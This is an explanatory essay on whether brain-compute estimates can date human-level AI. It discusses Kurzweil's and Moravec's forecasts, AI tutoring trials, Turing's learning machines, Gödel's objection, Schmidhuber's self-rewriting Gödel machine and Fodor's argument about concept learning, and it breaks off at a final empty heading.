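| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Image-recognition networks, scaled up from the visual cortex | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
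| Carlsmith, 2020 | Most that an ideal computer could do on the brain's 20 watts | about 7 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build it but not the smallest number that would work. Similarly, a machine organised differently from the brain might match it with much less computing power.

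### From 10¹⁶ to 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how Kurzweil gets from one brain to a date. In outline:

- At 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, ten billion brains perform 10²⁶.
- By 2030, the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so each year's new computers will perform 10²⁶, as many as all human brains.
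- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so each year's new computers will perform 10³⁵, a billion times as many as all human brains.

Kurzweil does not date the singularity to the early 2030s because he thinks the change will not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why a billionfold advantage should be the threshold. Using that threshold instead of equality makes the date more than a decade later.

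An error in the brain estimate matters less if computing keeps improving. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a record of a panel discussion, a critic suggests that the brain may be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thinks. Kurzweil replies that even a billionfold underestimate would delay his forecast by only 25 years. The table compares the delays he gives with those for two constant doubling times.

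| Brain estimate too low by | Kurzweil's delay | Doubling every year | Doubling every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 years | 10 years | 17 years |
| 1,000,000 | 17 years | 20 years | 34 years |
| 1,000,000,000 | 26 years | 30 years | 51 years |

The growth rate matters far more than the brain estimate. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ operations per second between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings, or about one every five months. Kurzweil's appendix has slower growth and reaches 10²⁶ for $1,000 around 2049. On its formula, if the brain estimate were a thousand times too low, correcting it would add only about six years. But if $1,000 bought 10¹³ operations per second in 2020, in line with Carlsmith's chip, and that amount doubles every 1.7 years, it would reach 10²⁶ in the early 2090s. If computing levels off first, a higher brain estimate could put the threshold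 permanently out of reach.

### Four assumptions behind the line

A forecaster who expects human-level AI to arrive when computers match the brain's estimated computing power has to assume that human ability stays fixed, that it lies on the same scale as machine ability, that computing power is what limits machines, and that a machine can acquire an adult's abilities without a human childhood. Theories of the singularity differ in which of these assumptions they require.

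| Thesis | Fixed human ability | Common scale | Computing power is the limit | No childhood needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates based on brain estimates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vinge's superhuman machines | No | Loosely | As a minimum | Yes |
| Good's intelligence explosion | No | For designing machines | No | For designing machines |
| Accelerating progress, as in Ulam's account of von Neumann | No | No | No | No |

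Good's argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power, because it applies once a machine can design machines better than people can, however much computing that takes. The argument still holds if people improve in the meantime, as long as the machines improve faster.

Moravec's figures show that ratings of computing power depend heavily on the task. By his estimate, a computer needs 10¹⁴ instructions per second to imitate a person, but a person imitating a computer by hand manages less than one. He rated Deep Blue at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second for chess but only 10⁹ as a general-purpose machine. METR's 2026 tests of coding and judgement found similar unevenness across tasks. A single trend line can therefore show when hardware reaches a certain speed, but not when machines can do everything people do.

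Moravec argued that computing power was the limit on AI, which had improved as fast as researchers got better hardware. Tracking a white line took a million instructions per second and following a road took a hundred million, and he expected the pattern to continue. But in 2011 supercomputers reached Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, without becoming as capable as people. Kurzweil had always said that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and expected brain research to supply the software. AI Impacts objects that he never compared how many years the hardware and the software would each take, so he had not shown that the software would arrive in time.

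The line also shows only the computing power needed to run a finished system. A computer fast enough to run a human-level system may be far too slow to train one. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

A twenty-year-old has lived for about 6 × 10⁸ seconds. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain has performed 6 × 10²³ operations in that time, and his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ gives totals from 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, but that limit is too loose to show whether they used more or less computation than a human upbringing. The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before the child was born.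 It also doesn't show whether text can replace a child's experience of living in a body among other people. Alan Turing proposed educating a machine much as one educates a child.

Moravec thought a machine's education could be long and expensive because it had to happen only once. Large computers at a factory would do the training, and every copy of the software would be "born" fully educated. Kurzweil made the same point about speech recognition. His team spent years teaching it to one computer, and any other computer could then download it in seconds. Modern AI companies work this way. People have to teach every child from the beginning, which is one reason human ability changes slowly.

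### IQ scores and AI tutors

Kurzweil wrote in *A singularity q + a* (2005) that biological intelligence is "essentially fixed in capacity", while machine intelligence doubles every year. But average IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points, or 0.2 standard deviations, a decade during much of the twentieth century, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. Scores rose much more on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with such puzzles.

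In some countries the trend later reversed. Norwegian conscripts' scores peaked among men born in the mid-1970s and then fell. The same rise and fall appears when brothers are compared, which suggests that upbringing, schooling or other environmental factors caused it, rather than a change in which families had children.

AI tutors might raise human ability faster, but trials reported in 2026 produced conflicting results. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone took part in an eight-week trial of teacher-led lessons using the company's AI. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.49, and pupils who were already strong gained most. An outside organisation set and ran the tests. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a similar gain of 0.32, with an interval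 of 0.06 to 0.59.

A longer trial, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), found much smaller gains. It followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years and measured gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the same practice software achieves without an AI tutor. The typical pupil sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of practice days.

How students use AI also matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 undergraduates access to ordinary chatbots while they studied a new topic. Those with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterward and 0.21 higher a week later, without AI. The benefit faded for those who had AI write for them, but they were only 9% of the AI users. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment in which software developers who used AI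 to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI.

These gains are small beside the growth claimed for machines. IQ points and test scores have no natural doubling time, but a rough comparison is possible if we generously assume that a gain of one standard deviation doubles what a person can do. Gaining three IQ points a decade would then double human ability every fifty years. A machine whose ability doubled every 1.7 years, and which was twenty years away from a fixed human level, would reach the rising level only about eight months later. A tutor that raised everyone's general ability once, by 0.3 standard deviations, would delay the machine by another six months, or by about one month if its ability doubled every 3.6 months. This probably overstates the tutor's effect, because the trials measured progress in particular subjects rather than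 general ability. Human ability is not fixed, but assuming that it is makes little difference to a forecast unless people improve much faster than they have so far.

### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expected people to improve that fast by merging with machines. In his 2005 account, tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect it to computers, and by the 2030s most of a person's intelligence would be nonbiological. Human ability would then rise along with that of machines. If the biological and machine parts started equal and only the machine part grew, doubling every year, the biological part would supply less than a thousandth of the total after ten years.

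Kurzweil now includes people merging with AI in his definition of the singularity. In 2005, he predicted that machines would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2045. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI at that date. The publisher's summary of his 2024 book gives the same date but a millionfold gain.

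Nobody has yet built the robots he described. Until something like them exists, people gain from AI mainly by using it as a tool. Whether the line for human ability rises depends on whether it includes what people can do with AI.

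## Turing's learning machine and Gödel's objection

Every estimate of the brain's computing power assumes that a computer performing enough operations could do what a mind does. The logician Kurt Gödel rejected that assumption, arguing that people's minds develop as they use them, so a machine limited to a fixed number of internal states might never match a human mind. If he was right, faster hardware alone will not bring machines to the human level. Gödel was criticizing Alan Turing's analysis of calculation, on which computer science still relies, although Turing later proposed machines that learn.

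### A person calculating by rule

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) described what such a person could calculate by following rules. Turing wanted to know whether any general procedure could determine which formulas of logic are provable, and he showed that none can.

Turing broke the work into its smallest parts. The person writes symbols in the squares of a long paper tape. There are finitely many kinds of symbol, because with infinitely many, some would look too similar to tell apart. The person can take in only a few squares at a glance, which is why nobody can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

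Turing treated the mind in the same way. The next step depends only on the symbols in view and the person's "state of mind" at that moment. He supposed that only finitely many states matter, because with infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the person would confuse them. He thought this restriction had little effect on computation, since a person can write more symbols on the tape instead of using a more complicated state of mind. Each step either changes one symbol or shifts attention to a nearby square, and the state of mind may change with it.

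A machine can do the same work from a table that gives, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Turing's first example has four states. In the first, the machine prints 0 and moves right. In the second, it moves right. In the third, it prints 1 and moves right. In the fourth, it moves right and returns to the first state. It prints alternating 0s and 1s forever, on every other square.

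Turing also gave a version of the argument that replaces the person's state of mind with a written note. The person does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets everything, leaving the note to explain how to continue. Since the note and the tape together determine the next note and the next tape, a machine can write out the whole sequence.

Turing's most important machine was the universal machine, which reads another machine's table from its own tape and does whatever that machine would do. Its table never changes, yet it can imitate a machine with any number of states. Turing wrote the first state as DA, the second as DAA, and so on, which means the thousandth state needs a longer string but no new symbol.

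### The child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered how to program a machine to pass for a person in typed conversation. He estimated the brain's storage capacity at 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits and favoured the lower figures. He thought 10⁹ digits, half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, would be enough for conversation, and that storing 10⁷ was already practicable. He thought faster machines were probably unnecessary, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

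The main problem was writing the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to 10⁹ digits if each works 333 days a year. By about 2000, ordinary home computers had 10⁹ binary digits of memory (125 megabytes) but could not hold a conversation, so the hardware came before the software, as with Kurzweil's estimate of the brain.

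As a shortcut, Turing proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", a guess that psychologists still dispute. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

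Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments. It would become more likely to repeat whatever came just before a reward and less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment. But if a teacher can communicate only through these signals, the amount of information conveyed cannot exceed the number of signals. Turing noted that a child learning a poem this way would have to be punished many times. He therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in a symbolic language as well. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

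Turing also answered an objection close to the one Gödel later made. The objection was that a machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so it is hard to see how learning could change them. Turing agreed that those rules never change. He said that learning changes more limited rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Congress passes and repeals laws by a procedure that the Constitution lays down. Similarly, a neural network's training procedure can stay fixed while it changes the network's weights.

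### Gödel's objection

In 1931 Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that a machine can list is enough to prove every truth about whole numbers. In a 1951 lecture he argued that if a machine could list every axiom that people will ever find evident, people could never prove that those axioms are consistent, so at least one mathematical problem would be unsolvable for human beings. He concluded that either such problems exist or the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", and he believed the second.

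In a short 1972 note, "A philosophical error in Turing's work", Gödel applied this view to Turing's states of mind. Chen (2022) quotes the note in full in *Intuition and Ingenuity*. Gödel took Turing to have argued that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones, and replied that "mind, in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". People understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and they keep acquiring new ones, so the number of distinguishable states of mind may be finite at every stage and still grow without limit.

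Gödel's example was set theory, where mathematicians have proposed a series of ever stronger axioms, each asserting the existence of larger infinite sets. He thought these axioms only spell out what the concept of a set already contains, so people find them by understanding the concept better. But he admitted that nobody understood this process well enough to turn it into "a well-defined procedure". He said it would take a substantial advance in understanding the basic concepts of mathematics to construct a procedure that people could carry out and that would compute something no machine can. The logician Stephen Kleene called the idea "pie in the sky", because a procedure in his sense needs complete instructions that one person can give another before the work starts.

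Turing probably did not make the error Gödel attributed to him. Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, notes that the 1936 paper concerns people carrying out a mechanical procedure, who are not supposed to deepen their understanding as they go. For that purpose, Turing could treat the mind as static. Chen adds that Turing never denied that a mind could have infinitely many states, and supposed only that a finite number "need be taken into account" in calculation.

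Gödel's view also depended on the belief that mind exists apart from matter, which few defenders of the singularity share. He told the logician Hao Wang that Turing's argument would be valid if no mind existed apart from matter and the brain worked basically like a digital computer. He thought the second assumption very likely, but called the first a prejudice of the time, which science would disprove, perhaps by finding that the brain has too few nerve cells to do what the mind does. Anyone who thinks that the brain does all of a person's thinking, and also accepts the second assumption, therefore cannot conclude that minds exceed machines.

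### A machine that adds states to its own table

A small example shows how much a machine can do when its number of states grows. The machine starts with one state, which prints 0, moves right and returns to itself. At the end of each round, the machine adds a new state that prints 1, moves right and leads back to the first state. The state that used to be last now leads to the new one.

| Round | States in the table | Printed in this round |
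|---|---|---|
| 1 | A prints 0, then A | 0 |
| 2 | A prints 0, then B; B prints 1, then A | 01 |
| 3 | A prints 0, then B; B prints 1, then C; C prints 1, then A | 011 |
| 4 | as before, but C leads to D; D prints 1, then A | 0111 |

The new states keep this machine from ever settling into a repeating pattern. It only moves right onto blank squares, so with a fixed table of n states it would return to an earlier state after at most n steps and repeat itself from then on.

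But a fixed machine that can reread its tape can print the same sequence. The second example in Turing's 1936 paper does this with only five states, printing 0 01 011 0111 and so on. It marks its place with temporary letters on the squares between the figures, so it stores on the tape the count that the growing machine stores in its states.

The method works for any machine that changes its table according to a rule. Turing observed that the universal machine's stored rules could be "taken out and exchanged for others". A program that never changes can imitate the growing machine by storing the current table, the name of the current state, and the figures printed so far. It looks up the current state, prints the figure and records the next state. When the next state is A, the round has ended, so the program redirects the last row of the stored table and adds another row. In round 1,000 the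 stored table has 1,000 rows and takes up about a million letters in Turing's notation.

More generally, let Tₙ be the table at stage n and wₙ everything on the tape at that point. If

Tₙ₊₁ = g(Tₙ, wₙ)

and a program can calculate g, then a single fixed program can produce every table in turn and do whatever each one prescribes. If the changes also depend on a teacher, the program must receive the same lessons. Wang made the same reply to Gödel. The stages of a mind's development might be related in a computable way, and in that case one machine that modifies itself could follow them all.

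A learner would go beyond computation only if no program could generate its changes. A sequence in Turing's paper, which he called δ, can illustrate this. Its nth figure is 1 if n is the number of a machine that prints figures forever, and 0 otherwise. Turing proved that no machine can print δ. But for any given length, a table with one state for each figure can print δ correctly that far. A machine that always added the right state would print the whole of δ, but no program can work out which state to add every time.

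A machine that decides its changes by tossing coins will almost certainly follow a sequence that no program generates, but it still cannot reliably print δ.

Evidence from human behaviour cannot settle the matter either. Everyone who has ever lived went through a finite number of changes, and a program can contain any finite list of them. A record of human thought, however long, would therefore fit both Gödel's view and the view that minds are computable.

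### Turing's succession of machines

The philosophers Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir argued in 2015 that Turing had already thought of the mind as developing. In their reading, a learning mind is a succession of machines, each with a finite table. There is a hint of this in Turing's 1936 paper, where he says that people might be able to calculate any given number of figures of δ, but that they would need "an essentially new method" from time to time. No program could supply all those methods in order, because running them one after another would print δ, which no program can do.

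Turing developed the idea in his 1938 doctoral thesis. He built a series of logical systems, each adding as an axiom a truth that the previous one could not prove. Together they prove every true statement of a certain simple form, but no machine can generate the whole series. Turing distinguished ingenuity, the ability to find a proof within a system, from intuition, the ability to judge without conscious reasoning that a new step is correct. In letters to the mathematician Max Newman, he took the incompleteness results to mean that mathematicians need many methods of checking proofs instead of one. Copeland calls this Turing's "multi-machine picture of mathematics" in *The Mathematical Objection*.

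The picture does not specify what selects the next machine. *Putting Natural Time into Science* (White and Banzhaf, 2018) summarizes Copeland and Shagrir's account, in which a mathematician was to choose it at first. Later suggestions included choosing at random and having each machine choose its successor. Eventually Turing proposed learning, in which a machine alters its own procedures through experience.

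If each machine chooses its successor by rule, the simulation argument applies and the whole succession amounts to one machine. If a mathematician chooses, the succession is computable only if the mathematician's choices are. Gödel and his critics disagree about whether those choices are computable.

In a 1948 report, Turing accepted that a machine not allowed to make mistakes must leave some mathematical questions unanswered, while people seem able to keep finding more powerful methods. But he argued that intelligence doesn't require being free of error, since mathematicians make mistakes and correct them, and a machine could do the same. He wrote that intelligence needs "initiative" as well as the "discipline" of following rules. He wanted to find out what initiative consists of in people and copy it in machines.

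Chen concludes that Turing and Gödel largely agreed. Both thought that something in human reasoning goes beyond any one formal system. But Gödel thought nobody could fully copy initiative in a machine, so a substantial disagreement remains.

### Ammon's defence of Gödel

Kurt Ammon has tried to construct a procedure of the kind Gödel lacked. He numbers all programs and considers those that return an answer for every whole number they receive. Suppose program j produces a list containing only such programs. A new program can then take any number n, run the nth program on the list with n as its input, and add 1 to the result. The new program also answers for every number, but for each n its answer differs from the nth program's, so it is not on the list. A computer can calculate the new program's number, ψ(j), from j.

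Ammon (2013), in *An Effective Procedure for Computing "Uncomputable" Functions*, uses this in a procedure with two inputs. The first is a number x, for which the procedure returns an answer. The second can hold the number of any list-making program and may change at any time. Whenever someone enters a program's number j, the procedure adds ψ(j) to its stored answers. No program entered can generate all of the procedure's answers, because entering it adds an answer that it does not produce. Ammon concludes that the procedure computes a function that no Turing machine can compute.

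The argument proves less than that. Ammon shows that a computer can carry out every operation in the procedure, so anything new must come in through the second input. Someone who starts by asking for the answer to 1 gets a fixed default, but gets ψ(j) if they enter j first. The answer therefore depends on what people have entered and when, not only on x, and a computer that received the same inputs in the same order would give the same answers. If a program supplied those inputs, a further program could generate every answer, and Ammon's proof implies only that nobody ever enters that further program.

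In a later version, *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* (2016), Ammon replaces the second input with perception. A "creative system" that sees an existing program can use it to produce something the program leaves out. Ammon argues that no program could produce everything such a system produces, because the system would notice the program and go beyond it. But a matching program could exist mathematically even if nobody had written it down or shown it to the system. Ammon also says that a computer with a camera could do the perceiving, so his argument supports the claim that a learner, whether a person or a suitably equipped machine, can go beyond any description it is given.

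### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite all of itself, including the part that decides what to rewrite. The program's name refers to Gödel's self-referring formulas, but its changes are all computable.

The program starts with two parts. One acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the cost of each operation and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also define the goal, for example the expected sum of future rewards,

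u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life and E stands for the expected value.

The searcher tests pairs, each a possible rewrite and a proof, looking for a proof that making the rewrite now will give a higher u than leaving the program as it is. When it finds one, the machine makes the change at once. The unchanged program could keep searching and find a better rewrite, so the proof must also show that changing now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the original way of searching.

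Gödel's theorem limits the design. Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful from the axioms, so the machine must ignore them however much computing power it has. One can construct environments and goals in which it never proves that any change is worthwhile. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs would take more time or memory than it has. The guarantee holds only if the axioms describe the world correctly, because a valid proof from false axioms can lead the machine to make a harmful change.

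Schmidhuber does not worry about the first limit, because he thinks people would be no better than a machine at handling a rewrite that nobody can prove useful. This understates what people do without proof. AI researchers usually adopt a new method because it does better in experiments. Mathematicians sometimes accept a new axiom that does not follow from the old ones, which was Gödel's main example of a developing mind. A machine can also change itself based on experiments, as Turing's child machine would have done, but it then loses the guarantee that each change is an improvement.

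### Unlimited growth can still be slow

If Gödel was right that people can reach mathematical truths that no machine can, then no computer could surpass people at every intellectual activity, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. But an intelligence explosion needs only machines that are better than people at designing machines. A computer might design better chips and training methods without ever matching the best mathematicians' understanding of infinite sets. Gödel's objection would rule out an explosion only if this design work also needed the kind of insight he had in mind, and he gave no reason to think so.

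If Gödel was wrong, the singularity does not follow either. The simulation argument shows that a fixed program can imitate any learner whose changes follow a computable rule, but it does not establish how long each change takes. Schmidhuber's machine might find its first useful rewrite within a second or never find one. Whether capability grows explosively depends on the returns to research, which have to be measured.

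Growth without limit can still be slow. The machine that adds one state per round takes longer over each later round, so after printing t figures it has only about √(2t) states. If it doubled its states after every round instead, the number would grow roughly in proportion to t. Both machines grow without limit and both are computable, but after a million figures the first has about 1,400 states and the second more than 500,000. Human understanding might likewise develop forever, as Gödel believed, and still fall further behind machines that improve faster.

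## Piaget, Fodor and whether learning can create new concepts

Gödel believed that people keep acquiring new abstract concepts as they use their minds. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a new concept. He presented the argument in October 1975 at Royaumont Abbey near Paris, in a debate between the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Piaget held that children rebuild their minds several times before they grow up. If he was right, and if machines must do the same, they might need time to develop that faster computers could not shorten.

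### Piaget's four stages

In Piaget's account, a baby starts with a few patterns of action, such as grasping, and fits new experiences into them. A baby who can grasp a rattle will try to grasp a ball the same way. Piaget called this assimilation. If the ball is too big for one hand, the baby changes the pattern and uses two. Piaget called this accommodation. From time to time the patterns no longer fit together well, and the child reorganises them into a more stable system, a process Piaget called equilibration.

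Piattelli Palmarini (2019), in *Reflections on Piaget*, looks back on the debate, which he organised, and gives the ages of Piaget's four stages.

| Stage | Age | What the child can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | birth to 2 | Learn by acting on objects |
| Pre-operational | 2 to 6 or 7 | Use words and images to stand for things |
| Concrete operations | 6 or 7 to 11 or 12 | Reason about objects and reverse an action in thought |
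| Formal operations | from 11 or 12 | Reason about abstract possibilities |

Each stage includes the mental operations of the one before and adds more powerful ones, just as multiplication builds on repeated addition. A child therefore cannot skip a stage.

Piaget's best-known test starts with two identical glasses of water. Once the child agrees they hold the same amount, the experimenter pours one into a taller, narrower glass and asks whether the amounts are still equal. Children under about seven usually say the taller glass has more. Older children point out that nobody added any water, or that pouring it back would make the glasses look the same again. Piaget thought the younger children could not yet reverse the pouring in their minds.

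Later psychologists found that Piaget had often set the ages too high. In a 1970s experiment by James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson, a "naughty" teddy bear disturbed a row of counters as if by accident. Children aged four to six were far more likely to say that the number was unchanged when the bear moved the counters than when an adult moved them on purpose. Children also pass some conservation tests years before others, but if their whole mind were reorganised, they should pass all the tests at about the same time.

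### Fodor's argument

Fodor denied that learning could ever make a mind more powerful in this way. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, record a symposium at which he set out his original argument:

- Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about it and testing the hypothesis against examples.
- The learner needs basic, or "primitive", concepts to state any hypothesis, so it cannot learn those concepts by testing hypotheses.
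- Most concepts are primitive, so most concepts are unlearned.

Psychologists often study concept learning by asking people to work out what a made-up word means. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives the example of a "dax", which is anything small or red. Suppose a learner has the concepts SMALL, RED and ROUND, and can combine them with AND, OR and NOT. The learner can tell eight kinds of object apart, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to divide those kinds into daxes and other things. Each time a teacher labels one of the kinds, the number of possibilities halves, until only one is left. The learner now knows what "dax" means, but could have formed any of the 256 concepts before the lesson.

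A learner without RED can tell only four kinds of object apart and has only 16 concepts. A large red ball and a large blue ball look the same to it, so no examples can teach it "small or red". Rule and Piantadosi note that training a neural network fits Fodor's description too. The network's design determines every possible setting of its weights, and training only selects one.

The third step has the strange implication that nobody learns the concept of a carburettor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared people for every future invention. Fodor replied that "unlearned" need not mean "innate", since experience might trigger a concept without teaching it, much as a newly hatched duckling becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees.

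By 2005 Fodor thought he could do without the third step. He argued that to test whether "bachelor" means "unmarried man", a person must think about unmarried men, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. But this argument treats every concept a mind could assemble as one it already has. With 20 yes-or-no features instead of three, there are about a million kinds of object, and the number of possible concepts has more than 315,000 digits. No learner could consider more than a tiny fraction of them, so finding a useful one is an achievement.

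### Papert's blob counter

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher who had worked with Piaget, answered Fodor and Chomsky with the example of a perceptron in *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms* (Papert, 1980). A perceptron is a simple neural network with many detectors, each of which receives input from a tiny patch of a picture. A central unit multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Feedback on the perceptron's mistakes is used to adjust the weights.

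The perceptron can learn to tell whether a picture contains fewer than, for example, four separate blobs, although no detector covers a whole blob. This works because the outline of any blob without holes turns through a total of 360 degrees, whatever its shape. Three blobs give 1,080 degrees, so the machine can count blobs by adding up small changes of direction. Someone who did not know this theorem could study the wiring and find nothing that resembled number. Papert concluded that whatever is innate in a child probably looks nothing like the adult concepts that grow from it.

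Chomsky and Fodor replied that the machine has the concept, and that how it gets the concept from simpler ones is a separate question. They were right that the perceptron never exceeds the power its design gave it. But the example makes Fodor's conclusion much less surprising, because the innate part can be a set of angle detectors instead of a huge stock of finished concepts.

### Carey's account of counting

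The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children do create new concepts, and her main example is number. *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* outlines her account. Children first learn "one, two, three" as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". At about 30 months, they hand over one fish when asked for one, but an arbitrary handful when asked for any larger number. They slowly learn to match the words up to "four" with small groups they can recognise at a glance. Then they realise that each step along the list means one more object, and apply this to the rest of the list.

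The higher number words serve as placeholders. *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts* explains that a learner can know how an empty symbol relates to other symbols before knowing what it means. A child knows that "seven" comes after "six" long before either word stands for a quantity.

Children take years to learn the first four numbers but then work out the larger ones without further teaching, according to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. Animals trained to use number labels did not learn the later labels any faster than the earlier ones. One of them, a parrot called Alex, may have been slow only because it had trouble pronouncing the words.

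The philosopher Georges Rey objects, as Rule and Piantadosi report, that a child must already be able to represent "one more" to see that the next number word means one more object. Rey accepts that children can do more with numbers after this step, but denies that they can represent anything they couldn't, in principle, represent before. Computer models of the process give him some support. *The compositional nature of number concepts* describes one in which a learner works out how to count, but starts with built-in operations from arithmetic and logic.

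### Five symbols at a time

Rule and Piantadosi answer Fodor by separating what a mind could do with unlimited time and memory from what it can do in practice. They argue that without those limits, human minds could carry out any computation, like Turing's universal machine. Learning can't add to the expressive power of such a mind, so concept learning must consist of something else.

Real minds have little working memory. Suppose a mind can combine only five symbols at once. It can't directly form a concept built from six primitives. But if it learns two groups of three primitives and gives each group a name, it can combine the two names. Psychologists call this chunking. If each name stands for five simpler things, two levels of names cover 25 primitives and ten levels cover almost ten million, while the mind still handles only five symbols at a time.

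Fodor accepted that memory limits affect what people can think but considered this theoretically uninteresting. These limits matter a great deal for forecasts, because forecasts concern what people and machines will actually be able to do. Chunking gives exponential growth if each level takes equally long to learn, but nothing in the example guarantees this.

### Re-coding what a child already knows

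Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a psychologist who had worked with Piaget in Geneva, studied what happens after a child has mastered a skill. *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* summarises her account. In it, children first learn a procedure that works, then re-code it in a more analytical form, and later re-code it again. They keep all the versions and use whichever suits the task. She gave the example of learning a piano piece. A beginner may be able to play it only from the start, but can later begin in the middle or invent variations.

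McClelland, in *Representational Redescription*, describes this as knowledge becoming open to reflection. Carassa and Tirassa object that the theory concerns how people use knowledge, not how the mind represents it. If so, re-coding doesn't refute Fodor, since a pianist who can start anywhere in a piece is still using the same notes. But it explains how someone can become more capable without learning new facts.

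At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler used a similar idea against Fodor's first step, arguing that newborns have no concepts with which to state a hypothesis, so they must form their first ones another way. She proposed that infants redescribe what they see using about 16 built-in notions, such as path, contact and container. Their first idea of an animal is something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things without touching them. Mandler agrees with Fodor that learning needs innate primitives, but she thinks a short list is enough.

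### Networks that grow

Fodor's argument assumes that a learner chooses from a fixed set of hypotheses. *The neural basis of cognitive development* (Quartz and Sejnowski, 1997) argues that the brain enlarges this set by growing new connections as it learns, so what a child learns changes what the child can learn later.

A small network shows how growth can add a concept. Let S be 1 if an object is small and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if it is red and 0 if not. A network with a single unit outputs "yes" if aS + bR > θ, where a and b are weights and θ is a threshold. Suppose it has to learn "small or red, but not both". It must output "yes" for each property alone, so a and b must both be greater than θ. It must output "no" when both are absent, so θ cannot be negative. But then a + b is also greater than θ, and the network wrongly outputs "yes" when both are present. Training cannot fix this.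 If the network adds a second unit, h, which equals 1 only when both properties are present, the rule S + R − 2h > 0.5 gives the right answer in all four cases.

Mareschal and Shultz (1997), in *From neural constructivism to children's cognitive development*, argue that networks that grow in this way can explain how children become able to represent more. Growth can also make learning faster. A large network needs many examples to rule out wrong answers, while one that starts small can add units only when the task requires them.

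Quartz and Sejnowski cite a 1990 experiment by Black and colleagues as evidence that learning also adds connections in real brains. One group of rats learned complex movements, while a control group exercised on easy tasks. The rats that learned had 25% more synapses on one type of cell in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The controls grew more blood vessels but had no significant increase in synapses, so exercise alone does not explain the difference. However, the experiment concerned movement rather than concepts. Quartz and Sejnowski also consider the number of synapses a poor measure of what a brain can represent, because the arrangement of synapses matters too.

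A defender of Fodor can reply that the rule for adding units was there from the start. A fixed program can contain both the small network and its growth rule, just as a fixed program could imitate the machine that added states to its own table, so in principle the program's power never changes. But the small network could not represent "small or red, but not both" until it grew, and that growth might have taken a long time.

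### Could a machine grow up faster?

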